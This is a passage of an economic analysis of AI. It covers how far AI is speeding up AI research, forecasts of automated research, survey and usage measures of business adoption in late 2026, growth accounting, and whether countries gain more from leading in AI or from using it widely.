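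Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what a doubling of the pace of AI progress would imply for the researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each contributes half at first, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's part in the acceleration.

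Researchers also need computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. Making software progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, so she puts today's figure at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. The result is sensitive to the equal weighting. If labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold speedup would need 4.8 times as much labour instead of nine.

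OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If failures were independent, a project with five such tasks in a row would succeed without help only about 2 percent of the time (0.46^5). The agents can still save a lot of time if people check and retry each step. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day, and quotes OpenAI as saying that people are still central to AI development.

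Research also requires judgement, and models are weaker at that. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the length of task models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, whose group had seen reviewers reject research papers by leading agents, said he was not surprised.

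These findings are compatible with a large speedup, because people can choose the questions while agents do most of the coding. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks the low apples. The robot may quickly pick most of the fruit, but a person still has to climb for the rest. The gain continues only if new low fruit keeps appearing or the robot learns to reach higher. Agents would have to become much better at choosing what to work on before AI research could run without people.

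### Forecasts of automated research

METR's study led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, to shorten its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than use the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

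They used several methods, which gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the trend in researchers' own estimates of their speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Running the group's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

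The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it seems, because several of them depend on data from Anthropic. METR's study also influenced the forecasts more than any other evidence. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

The group first overestimated the pace of AI progress and then, if METR is right, underestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November.

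### From faster research to faster growth

Aschenbrenner made the strongest claim for automated research in *Situational Awareness*. He thought automating AI research would be "enough", even if robots and some professions lagged behind, because the automated researchers would solve the remaining problems. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) starts from that claim.

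Trammell and Korinek reach a more cautious conclusion in their review of growth models for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. The 5 percent automation in other sectors is therefore important in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, because research on better AI has to raise productivity somewhere else before most people become richer.

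Faster research also shortens only part of the wait. Suppose AI would take six years to reach some level of ability at the old pace of research, and its use would then take nine years to grow from 10 to 90 percent, as in the substantial scenario. Doubling the pace of research would save three of the fifteen years. To save much more, the more capable AI would also have to spread faster, by doing its own integration, helping new firms grow, or learning on the job as Patel describes.

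Automating physical work would need robots as well as better models. AI might design the robots and write their software quickly, and one improvement could reach every compatible machine at once. But factories would still have to build the robots. If they made one million general-purpose robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would take ten years to make a billion. Robots that could build robots might double production faster, as long as they had enough materials and energy.

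## How far AI has spread by late 2026

At the end of 2025, survey estimates of AI use in American business ranged from 18 to 78 percent. None of these figures is obviously wrong, because researchers asked different people about different kinds of use. The differences help show how far AI had spread into ordinary work.

### Why surveys disagree

The lowest figure comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper from the Bureau, puts use between November 2025 and January 2026 at 18 percent when each firm counts once, and at 32 percent when each firm counts in proportion to its employees. The figures differ because large firms are few but employ most workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all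 firms but employ 56 percent of workers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve. If every one of those firms used AI and no other firm did, use would be 0.9 percent by the first method and 56 percent by the second.

Other surveys question workers or executives. The table gives their results for late 2025.

| Who answers | What counts as use | Share |
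|---|---|---|
| Firms (Census Bureau) | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employees | The same | 32% |
| Workers (Real-Time Population Survey) | Generative AI at work | 41% |
| The same | Generative AI at work daily in the past week | 12% |
| Executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty), weighted by employees | Language models anywhere in the firm | 54% |
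| The same | Any AI anywhere in the firm | 78% |

Allen thinks the gap between the 18 and 78 percent estimates comes mainly from which firms each survey samples and how much weight it gives large ones. But weighting by employees raises the Census Bureau's estimate by only 14 points, which suggests that these differences explain less of the 60-point gap than Allen thinks. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in what respondents count as use. An executive may count a few licences in one department, whereas the Census Bureau originally designed its question to capture substantial use. Allen also notes that executives may feel pressure to report using AI, and that about a tenth of Census respondents don't know whether their business uses it.

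Small changes in a survey's wording can affect measured AI use as much as real changes in use do. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about using AI in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that use by that measure rose from 3.7 percent of firms in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. When the Bureau started asking about any business function, the figure rose to about 18 percent. In manufacturing it rose from about 5 to 12 percent, presumably because many factories used AI in the office but not on the production line.

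The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, writes that an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", with a note giving the former name. So far the new wording seems to have made little difference to the results. According to figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6 percent of firms reported using AI in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2 percent in the first with the new. The latest figure, for the two weeks to November 1, is 25.0 percent.

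These figures allow a rough check on the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, in which the odds of use grow at a constant rate, κ. Averaging four surveys at each end to reduce noise, use rose from 17.5 percent of firms in early December 2025 to 23.9 percent in mid-September 2026. The odds rose from 0.212 to 0.313 in 0.77 years, so

κ = ln(0.313 / 0.212) / 0.77 ≈ 0.51 per year.

This κ equals the one in their substantial scenario. If κ stayed at this value, half of all firms would be using AI by about the end of 2028. Uptake seems to have sped up, with κ rising from about 0.4 in the first half of the period to about 0.6 in the second, though sampling error could explain part of the rise. But the scenarios' κ describes the share of task instances done with AI, whereas this κ describes the share of firms that used AI at least once in a fortnight.

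Payment records avoid some of the problems with surveys but have others. Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and expense software, tracks how many of its customers pay for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the share at 55.9 percent in September 2026, more than twice the Census figure for that month. Ramp's customers may well be quicker than other firms to buy new software, so *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, goes too far in describing this share as more than half of all businesses. The measure also counts firms with only a single small subscription and misses free use.

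### How heavily firms use AI

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The American data came from the Survey of Business Uncertainty. On average across the four countries, 69 percent of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

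More than 90 percent of them reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. Some of these answers are unsurprising, since 31 percent of the firms didn't use AI. But even among the firms that did, at most about one in six reported an effect on productivity.

Another survey of American executives was slightly more favourable. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that executives reported positive effects on productivity, although the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. The gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. The two surveys may disagree less than they seem to. If AI helps a manager finish a report in half the time, the manager will probably feel more productive, but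 the firm's sales per employee won't change until someone puts the saved time to use.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also expected AI, on average, to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 percentage points a year. If that came on top of growth of about 2 percent a year, the country's productivity would grow by nearly 3 percent a year. That would be a large improvement by recent standards but far less than the fast account requires.

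These forecasts could easily be too low, because the executives gave them before most of 2026's advances, but they could also be too high. According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' plans for using AI with what happened six months later. Firms overestimated how much use would grow in 2023, but their predictions were close by late 2025, when just over 20 percent expected to use AI and about 21 percent did. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries, so firms seem better at predicting whether they will use AI than what they will gain from it.

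Usage records are better than surveys at showing how deeply AI is used, though each set covers only one provider or one group of companies. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations in Anthropic's Claude app with use through its programming interface, which lets a firm build the model into its own software. It classed 77 percent of business use through the interface as automation, meaning that Claude did the task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half of use in the app. Within the app, the share of conversations in which people handed over a complete task rose from 27 to 39 percent in the eight months to August 2025. Current figures are probably higher, because more capable agents arrived in 2026.

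In the same records, the tasks that businesses gave Claude most often tended to cost more than the rarer ones, so price does not appear to have been the main obstacle to wider use. Appel and colleagues think the harder problem for complex work may be giving the model the right background information, which in some firms is out of date or scattered.

Company filings give a stricter measure of deep use among large firms. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score large American companies' use of AI from 1 to 5, based on their annual reports. In 2025, 11 percent of the companies had AI deeply embedded across the business, and another 10 percent used it in production with definite financial goals. The combined share was 5 percent in 2022. In the technology sector it reached 62 percent, but it was far lower elsewhere. Companies with deep use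 had higher profit margins, but Yu and colleagues found no link between AI use and revenue per employee. The scores probably miss some uses, because companies don't have to describe every AI tool their staff use.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Code per person, sales per salesperson and the number of contracts processed also rose. But an hour of an agent's work is not necessarily worth an hour of a person's, and the agents produced more than people could check. Even staff outside technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic makes the agents, employs people who are unusually good at using them and has few old procedures to replace, so its experience is better evidence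 of what is possible than of what other firms will do soon.

### Countries, industries and firm sizes

AI use differs much more between countries than between American firms. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a value of 1 means average use per working-age person. In August 2025 Israel had the highest value, at 7, followed by Singapore at 4.57. India's was 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2. Singapore therefore used Claude about 17 times as much per working-age person as India. Some of these differences could reflect preferences for other companies' models, but such preferences probably don't explain why use rose strongly with national income.

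Countries differed in how they used AI, too. Coding made up more than half of Claude use in India but only about a third worldwide, and people in countries with heavy use applied Claude to a wider range of work. Comin and Mestieri found that countries also differed in how deeply they used earlier technologies.

AI use is highest in American industries where people work mostly with information. In late March 2026, 45 percent of firms in the information sector, which includes software publishers, used AI, according to Census Bureau figures quoted by Yu and colleagues. For the end of 2025, Allen gives figures of about 33 percent in professional services and 30 percent in finance. Health care was slightly above the national average in early October 2026, at 27.6 percent, but nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

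Large firms use AI the most, but the smallest firms use it more than slightly larger ones do. In Willison's averages of the Census surveys up to early October, 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine and 23.3 percent of those with one to four. Very small firms may find it easier to change how they work. Young firms also use AI more, and many of them are small.

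Large firms are probably also increasing their lead in how deeply they use AI. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. McKinsey's respondents are not a representative sample of firms, so the change over the year is more informative than the levels. If that change is real, average AI use weighted by employees will rise faster than the share of firms using AI, because the deeper use is in large firms, where most people work.

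### Growth from building AI and from using it

A building boom can raise GDP well before the new equipment makes anyone more productive. Spending on a data centre counts as investment when builders put it up and fill it with servers, whether or not it later proves useful. Its contribution to growth depends on how much that spending rises from one year to the next, after subtracting imports. Suppose that in a $30 trillion economy, spending on data centres rises from $400 billion to $600 billion. If everything were made domestically, this would add about 0.7 percentage points to growth. If 60 percent of the spending went on imported equipment, it would add less than 0.3 points. If spending then stayed at $600 billion, it would add nothing to the following year's growth.

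The national accounts do not record AI investment separately. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) approximate it by adding up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracting imports. They find that these categories contributed "meaningfully" to growth from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, with software and computer equipment adding the most. The net contribution varied widely because imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. The estimate also includes some software and computers that firms would have bought without AI.

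The contribution from using AI is even harder to measure. When a law firm pays $1 million for an AI service, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises and the law firm's falls by the same amount, unless the law firm produces more or spends less on something else. Any such gain appears in the law firm's productivity, mixed with everything else that affects it.

The simple formula from Korinek and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much AI has raised TFP. With their values for mid-2026, the total gain is 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30, or about 0.25 percent. With their higher starting value for the gain per use, 0.45 instead of 0.30, it is about 0.4 percent. Over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about 0.1 points of growth a year. These estimates could be off by a factor of two or three, mostly because nobody knows the diffusion share well. If firms employing 32 percent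 of workers use AI, and they use it in a third of the instances where it could help, the share is about 0.11. If they use it in only a tenth, the share is 0.03. Still, building data centres has probably added more to American growth so far than using AI has.

In the most thorough assessment to date, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff also found that AI's effects on productivity across the economy appeared small (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they attribute most of the increase to causes that predate generative AI. The effects on jobs also appeared small and somewhat mixed. The clearest effects were on investment and prices. Demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and software prices had risen too, enough to raise headline inflation.

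Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so their paper, which appeared in November, largely misses the newest models. Despite the small effects so far, they think large and persistent effects on productivity are likely, and that most of the transition lies ahead.

The information sector may already show a larger effect on productivity. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that since the arrival of generative AI, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. An early effect should appear there, because information firms use AI the most. But the sector also includes firms that sell software and AI services, and Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Rapid growth in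 AI developers' sales could raise the sector's measured productivity even if other information firms gained little from using AI.

Soto and colleagues looked at broader groups of industries and found less evidence that AI has raised productivity. Productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, which they define as information, finance, and professional and business services, than in less exposed ones. But growth trends in both groups have been fairly consistent over time, so the difference may have little to do with AI. However, a real acceleration in the information sector could be hard to see within such a large group.

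### What would separate the two accounts first

Small effects by late 2026 fit both the slow and the fast account. Under the slow account, firms have barely begun to reorganise, and the gains will arrive over decades. Under the fast account, the models that could do most of the work are only months old or still to come, and firms are spending heavily before they see gains, as the J-curve predicts. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, all three scenarios start from the same values in mid-2026, so evidence up to that date cannot favour any of them.

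The share of task instances done with AI should be among the first measures to differ between the scenarios. From 10 percent in mid-2026, it grows to about 12, 16 or 19 percent by mid-2027, depending on the scenario. A well-designed survey could detect the difference between 12 and 19 percent, but it probably wouldn't be visible in GDP, because a 7-point difference in use changes output by at most about 0.25 percent when the other inputs are held at their mid-2026 values.

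No official series measures this share. The Census Bureau's biweekly figure records only whether a firm used AI at all, so a bank where one team uses AI to summarise meetings counts as much as one that has automated its loan office. Better proxies would be the share of employees who use AI daily, the hours agents run, and spending on AI per employee. These matter more at ordinary firms than at AI companies. A sharp rise in these measures at hospitals, insurers and manufacturers soon after the release of a better model would support the fast account. A continued rise in the number of firms using AI, with little change in daily use, would support the slow one.

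The next sign would be results that firms can see. If Yotzov and colleagues repeated their survey in late 2027 and nine in ten executives still reported no effect on productivity, it would be hard to believe that growth was about to reach 10 percent a year. A drop to five in ten would be strong evidence that the gains were spreading beyond software, but it would not show how large they were. Comparing sales and costs at heavy and light users of AI would help researchers estimate the size of the gains, as long as they accounted for well-run firms tending to adopt AI first.

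Soto and colleagues suggest watching the gap in productivity growth between the industries most and least exposed to AI, which should widen before national productivity growth changes much. If AI raised annual productivity growth by 2 percentage points in industries that make up 30 percent of the economy, the gap would widen by 2 points, but national growth would rise by only 0.6 points. To count as evidence of AI's effect, the gap would have to widen beyond its earlier trend, and for finance and professional services as well as the sector that sells AI.

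Investment in data centres is a poor guide to how far AI has spread, although it is the easiest of these figures to follow. Companies build data centres because they expect demand, so a boom shows that investors expect AI to spread quickly, and they could be wrong. Soto and colleagues would treat a boom as a sign of broader change only if productivity also rose. A fall in investment would also be ambiguous, since it could result from disappointing demand, expensive credit or a shortage of electricity.

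## Whether a country gains more from leading or from wide use

A government can spend money on AI to help build better models or to help more people use existing ones. Building better models may give the country a frontier lead, meaning that it has the most capable systems. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that earlier general-purpose technologies did more for the countries that spread them widely than for those that invented them.

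### Ding's theory and its rival

Ding argues that a country's gains from a new technology come decades after its invention, and in most of the economy at once. He is arguing against an older theory, in which a country rises by dominating the most important new industries of its time. In that theory the gains come early and in a few industries, where the country's firms enter first and earn close to monopoly profits.

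Hulten's theorem, the rule behind the simple formula for AI's gains, shows why wide use of a technology could matter more than leadership in one industry. If an industry that makes up 3 percent of the economy doubles its productivity, national productivity rises by about 2 percent. If a technology raises productivity by only 10 percent in industries that make up 60 percent of the economy, national productivity rises by nearly 6 percent. The industry that doubled its productivity would have to make up about 8 percent of the economy to match that gain.

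Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions.

| Period | Country that pulled ahead | What it spread widely | Industries the rival theory stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain | Machinery and the factory system | Textiles, steam engines |
| Second Industrial Revolution | United States | Machine tools, interchangeable parts | Chemicals, electrical goods |
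| Late twentieth century | United States | Computers | Consumer electronics |

The British case is weak evidence for choosing between the theories, because Britain was strong in textiles and steam engines as well as in spreading machinery. The American rise in the late nineteenth century is better evidence. Germany had the leading chemists and made the breakthroughs, but American firms applied basic chemical processes across many more industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, and the rival theory implied that it would overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to computers spreading further through the American economy, including its services. But American companies also led the world in two frontier technologies, microprocessors and packaged software.

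Ding mainly credits what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. A few brilliant inventors may be enough for a breakthrough, but thousands of competent people have to adapt it to particular mills, factories and offices. The institutions that trained these people changed with each industrial revolution, from mechanics' institutes with evening lectures in Britain to university degrees in computer science in the United States. Because three revolutions are very few cases, Ding also compares software training and the spread of computers across a larger group of countries.

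### Objections

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a debate with Ding about his book, David Kang thinks Japan's failure to catch up with the United States has a simpler explanation than Ding does. Japan had far fewer people, and its governments avoided reforms, so its economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. China has four times the American population and could match American output with a quarter of the income per head.

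Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. In the early 1990s Japan's GDP reached 71 percent of America's, and its GDP per head reached about 85 percent. China's GDP is now about 65 percent of America's, and its GDP per head is about 16 percent. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough index of 0.6 for Japan at its peak and 0.1 for China today. But the comparison depends heavily on exchange rates. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy is already larger than America's, which would put its index above 0.25.

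Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, since governments can't be sure which technologies will become general-purpose, and that few politicians plan for a payoff decades away. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many fields have patents that mention a technology. He also thinks governments can learn from the theory what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. His defence seems fair in the case of AI, which already has uses in most industries.

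A harder problem is that Ding does not specify in advance which kinds of training work. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that he partly infers which institutions are good from their results, and he concedes that he leaves the exact arrangements open. They also ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI agents can connect models to a firm's records and test the results, a country may need fewer engineers to spread AI, and access to the best agents may matter more. So far agents have succeeded unevenly at technical work, so engineers still have plenty to do, but the part of Ding's theory about training probably applies less well to AI than the rest.

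In his book, Ding judged the United States better placed than China to spread AI. China did well on research spending, publications and patents, but worse on software training and on use by firms. That judgement predates China's current push for adoption.

### When a lead is worth little

Suppose two countries are alike except that one gets every new model six months later. If AI adds 1 percentage point a year to growth, the country that gets models later stays about 0.5 percent poorer than the other. Differences in how widely countries use AI can last much longer than six months. In the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, use takes about nine years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

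A lead also tends to erode. In a 2023 essay, *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, Schneider and Mittelsteadt expected any American advantage in algorithms to be "fleeting at best". Researchers change employers and publish their methods, and spies steal models. Amodei had said that a state would succeed in stealing Anthropic's models if it made this its top priority. Developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Schneider and Mittelsteadt also expected the American lead in chips to be less secure than it looked, because Chinese firms could smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and Chinese manufacturers were perhaps a year or two from rough parity with Nvidia.

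Three years later, the forecast about models looks more accurate than the one about chips. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American systems. But in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a 2026 commentary for the research institute MERICS, Arcesati still describes Chinese AI companies as short of computing power and Huawei, the main domestic chip designer, as struggling to catch up.

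Most countries can't realistically expect to lead in AI, but in normal conditions they can buy the AI they need. A hospital in Lisbon can rent an American model or run a Chinese one on its own machines. If AI raised a country's output by 8 percent and its users paid foreign suppliers 1 percent of output, the country would keep most of the gain. Competition from open-weight models should hold the price down.

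The leading country still earns revenue from selling AI abroad. Economies outside the United States produce very roughly $90 trillion a year. If they spent 1 percent of that on American AI, the revenue would be $900 billion, or about 3 percent of American GDP, before the cost of providing the service. A smaller lead or cheaper rivals would quickly reduce that revenue.

### When a lead is worth a great deal

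The case for leading is strongest if AI automates AI research. Suppose one developer is six months behind another, and each doubles its speed of progress when it automates its research. In the six months before the follower automates, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, while the follower makes half as much. The gap in ability doubles, although the follower is still six months behind in time.

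The delay itself grows only if something stops the follower from repeating the leader's progress. The follower might have fewer chips, or the leader might stop publishing its methods and selling its best models. Without such an obstacle, recursive self-improvement makes a given delay more harmful to the follower but doesn't make it permanent.

Fast progress has a similar effect even without full automation. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. If the doubling time were 7.2 months, the older model could handle tasks more than half as long. The gap matters less for some work, such as processing invoices, which a six-month-old model may do well, but a drug company competing for a patent could lose it by using that model.

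Ding's cases offer little guidance here, because none of the technologies he studied did the research that improved it. His theory is more relevant under the slow account, because followers would have decades to catch up. Under the fast account, a leader might gain a large economic or military advantage before wide use elsewhere could offset it.

A lead also matters more if foreign suppliers might cut off access. They could do so to prevent misuse, to save scarce computing for their own research, or to comply with a government order. Arcesati notes that the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to vetted Chinese customers after earlier American restrictions, but that China still wants to depend less on foreign chips.

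One of those restrictions was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, where "diffusion" referred to which countries could obtain the technology rather than how many firms used it. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025. It limited exports of advanced AI chips and of the parameters of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

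Building a domestic supplier insures a country against being cut off from foreign models. Suppose relying on a weaker domestic model costs a country 1 percent of output a year, while losing access to a foreign one would cost 10 percent for one year. The domestic model is worth its cost if the chance of a cutoff is above 10 percent a year. If firms could switch to an open-weight model, reducing the loss from a cutoff to 3 percent, the chance would have to be above 33 percent. For many countries, a tested plan for switching may therefore be better value than a national frontier model.

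Military uses weaken the argument for buying from abroad, because a country can't count on a rival to sell it the best weapons or cyber tools. A small difference in capability can also decide a military contest, whereas a bank with a slightly worse model still gets most of the benefit. The defence section of the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) refers to an expectation that frontier models could bring "strategic and military superiority". This expectation is a reason for concern, but it isn't evidence that they will. Armed forces also have trouble adopting AI, because they have to buy and test the systems and train people to use them. A force that does this well with a slightly older model could beat one that does it badly with a newer model.

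### Where the two goals compete

The most direct trade-off between leading and wide use is over computing power. If a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for research and training, it has 40,000 left to serve customers. Moving 20,000 chips from research and training to customers would increase its capacity to serve them by half and cut its research computing by a third. The same trade-off applies to the electricity that runs the chips. This trade-off is harder in China, where chips are scarcer.

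Governments face a similar choice over engineers and public money. An engineer who joins a frontier laboratory is not available to a hospital or a machine-tool maker. Policies that favour domestic suppliers can also slow use in the short run. China encourages its data centres to switch from American to Chinese chips. This may protect users if the supply of American chips is later cut off, but it probably gives them less computing for their money now.

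Leading and wide use can also support each other. Customers' payments help fund the next model, and their complaints show developers what to fix. Chips bought for training can later run models for users. Firms also use AI for more of their work when models improve. Wide use does less to help a country lead when its firms use foreign models, because most of the revenue and much of the feedback go abroad.

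In *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, Shiva Goel and Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue that a country should both lead in AI and use it widely. French and German engineers led the early car industry, but their cars stayed a luxury. The United States built the mass market with assembly lines, higher wages and roads. Goel and Pearl praise American policy for expanding the supply of chips and energy, but worry that the rest of the economy won't create enough demand to justify the investment.

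### Three national strategies

China, the United States and the European Union all published strategies in 2025 that cover both goals, with different emphasis. China's is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. The United States published its AI Action Plan in July, and the European Union's is the Apply AI Strategy.

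| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption target | Above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | None | 75% of businesses by 2030, from an earlier programme |
| What the target counts | "Penetration" of smart devices and AI agents | No target | Businesses using cloud computing, data analysis or AI |
| Public money | No total in the plan; reportedly up to 500 billion yuan more for chips | No budget in the plan | About €1 billion for Apply AI |
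| Official figures for use | Above 80% in "key industries"; above 30% of larger manufacturers (late 2026) | 25.0% of firms (late 2026) | 13.5% of businesses (2025 strategy's baseline) |

#### China

China is pursuing leadership in AI as well as wide use. AI Plus covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council also calls for better models, chips and data, and expects demand for new applications to prompt research breakthroughs. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report of up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in further subsidies for the chip industry alone.

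The 90 percent target is loosely defined. It applies to AI agents and "new generation smart terminal devices", which the State Council says include connected cars, phones, home appliances and wearables. Geopolitechs' *China releases AI Plus policy* interprets the 2027 target as use by more than 70 percent of people in China. On that reading, people buying new phones could do much to meet the target even if their employers changed nothing. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the plan gives no guidance on how to measure penetration. Three government agencies have since defined "AI agent", according to China Policy's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, but the definition doesn't settle whose use counts.

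Arcesati treats the percentages as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. More detailed plans set goals that are easier to check. A plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications. But these goals mostly measure what suppliers offer, and factories could leave much of it unused.

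Official figures on China's progress vary as much as the American surveys do. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that the national planning agency puts AI's penetration rate in key industries above 80 percent. Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official as saying that just over 30 percent of manufacturers above a minimum size had adopted AI. Both could be true if the planning agency counts any use anywhere in an industry or a large company, but Xinhua does not explain the measure. The 30 percent figure is more useful because it is at least clear which firms it covers. It is well above the 12 percent of American manufacturers that reported using AI in late 2025, but the American figure includes small firms and is about a year older.

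China has also set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where firms can test applications and help turn the results into standards. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that the country has over 10,000 advanced smart factories, which use AI for tasks such as inspecting products and diagnosing faults. These counts don't show how much more the factories produce. Arcesati suggests judging the policy by output per worker in each industry, and warns that many local governments promoting AI Plus are short of cash.

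#### The United States

The AI Action Plan gives more weight to leading than to wide use. It aims to speed up American innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and sell American technology abroad. It also treats slow adoption as a bottleneck. According to Goel and Pearl, its remedies are regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some rules relaxed), shared standards and lighter regulation, alongside exports of complete packages of AI technology.

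The plan recommends actions to federal agencies but sets no target for AI use, so it doesn't define adoption either. The nearest measure is the Census Bureau's biweekly survey, which counts firms that have recently used AI at all. Private companies pay for most of the American effort to build frontier models, so public budgets are a poor guide to the country's priorities. Arcesati contrasts American spending on superintelligence with China's focus on particular industries, but much of that contrast is between American companies and the Chinese government.

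#### The European Union

Apply AI puts more emphasis on use, especially by smaller firms. Under its "AI first" policy, the Commission asks companies and public bodies to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve. It also has programmes for sectors such as health care, robotics and manufacturing. The €1 billion comes from existing funds and amounts to a little over €2 for each EU resident. The reported Chinese chip subsidies would be about 60 times as large, though they serve a different purpose and may cover a different period.

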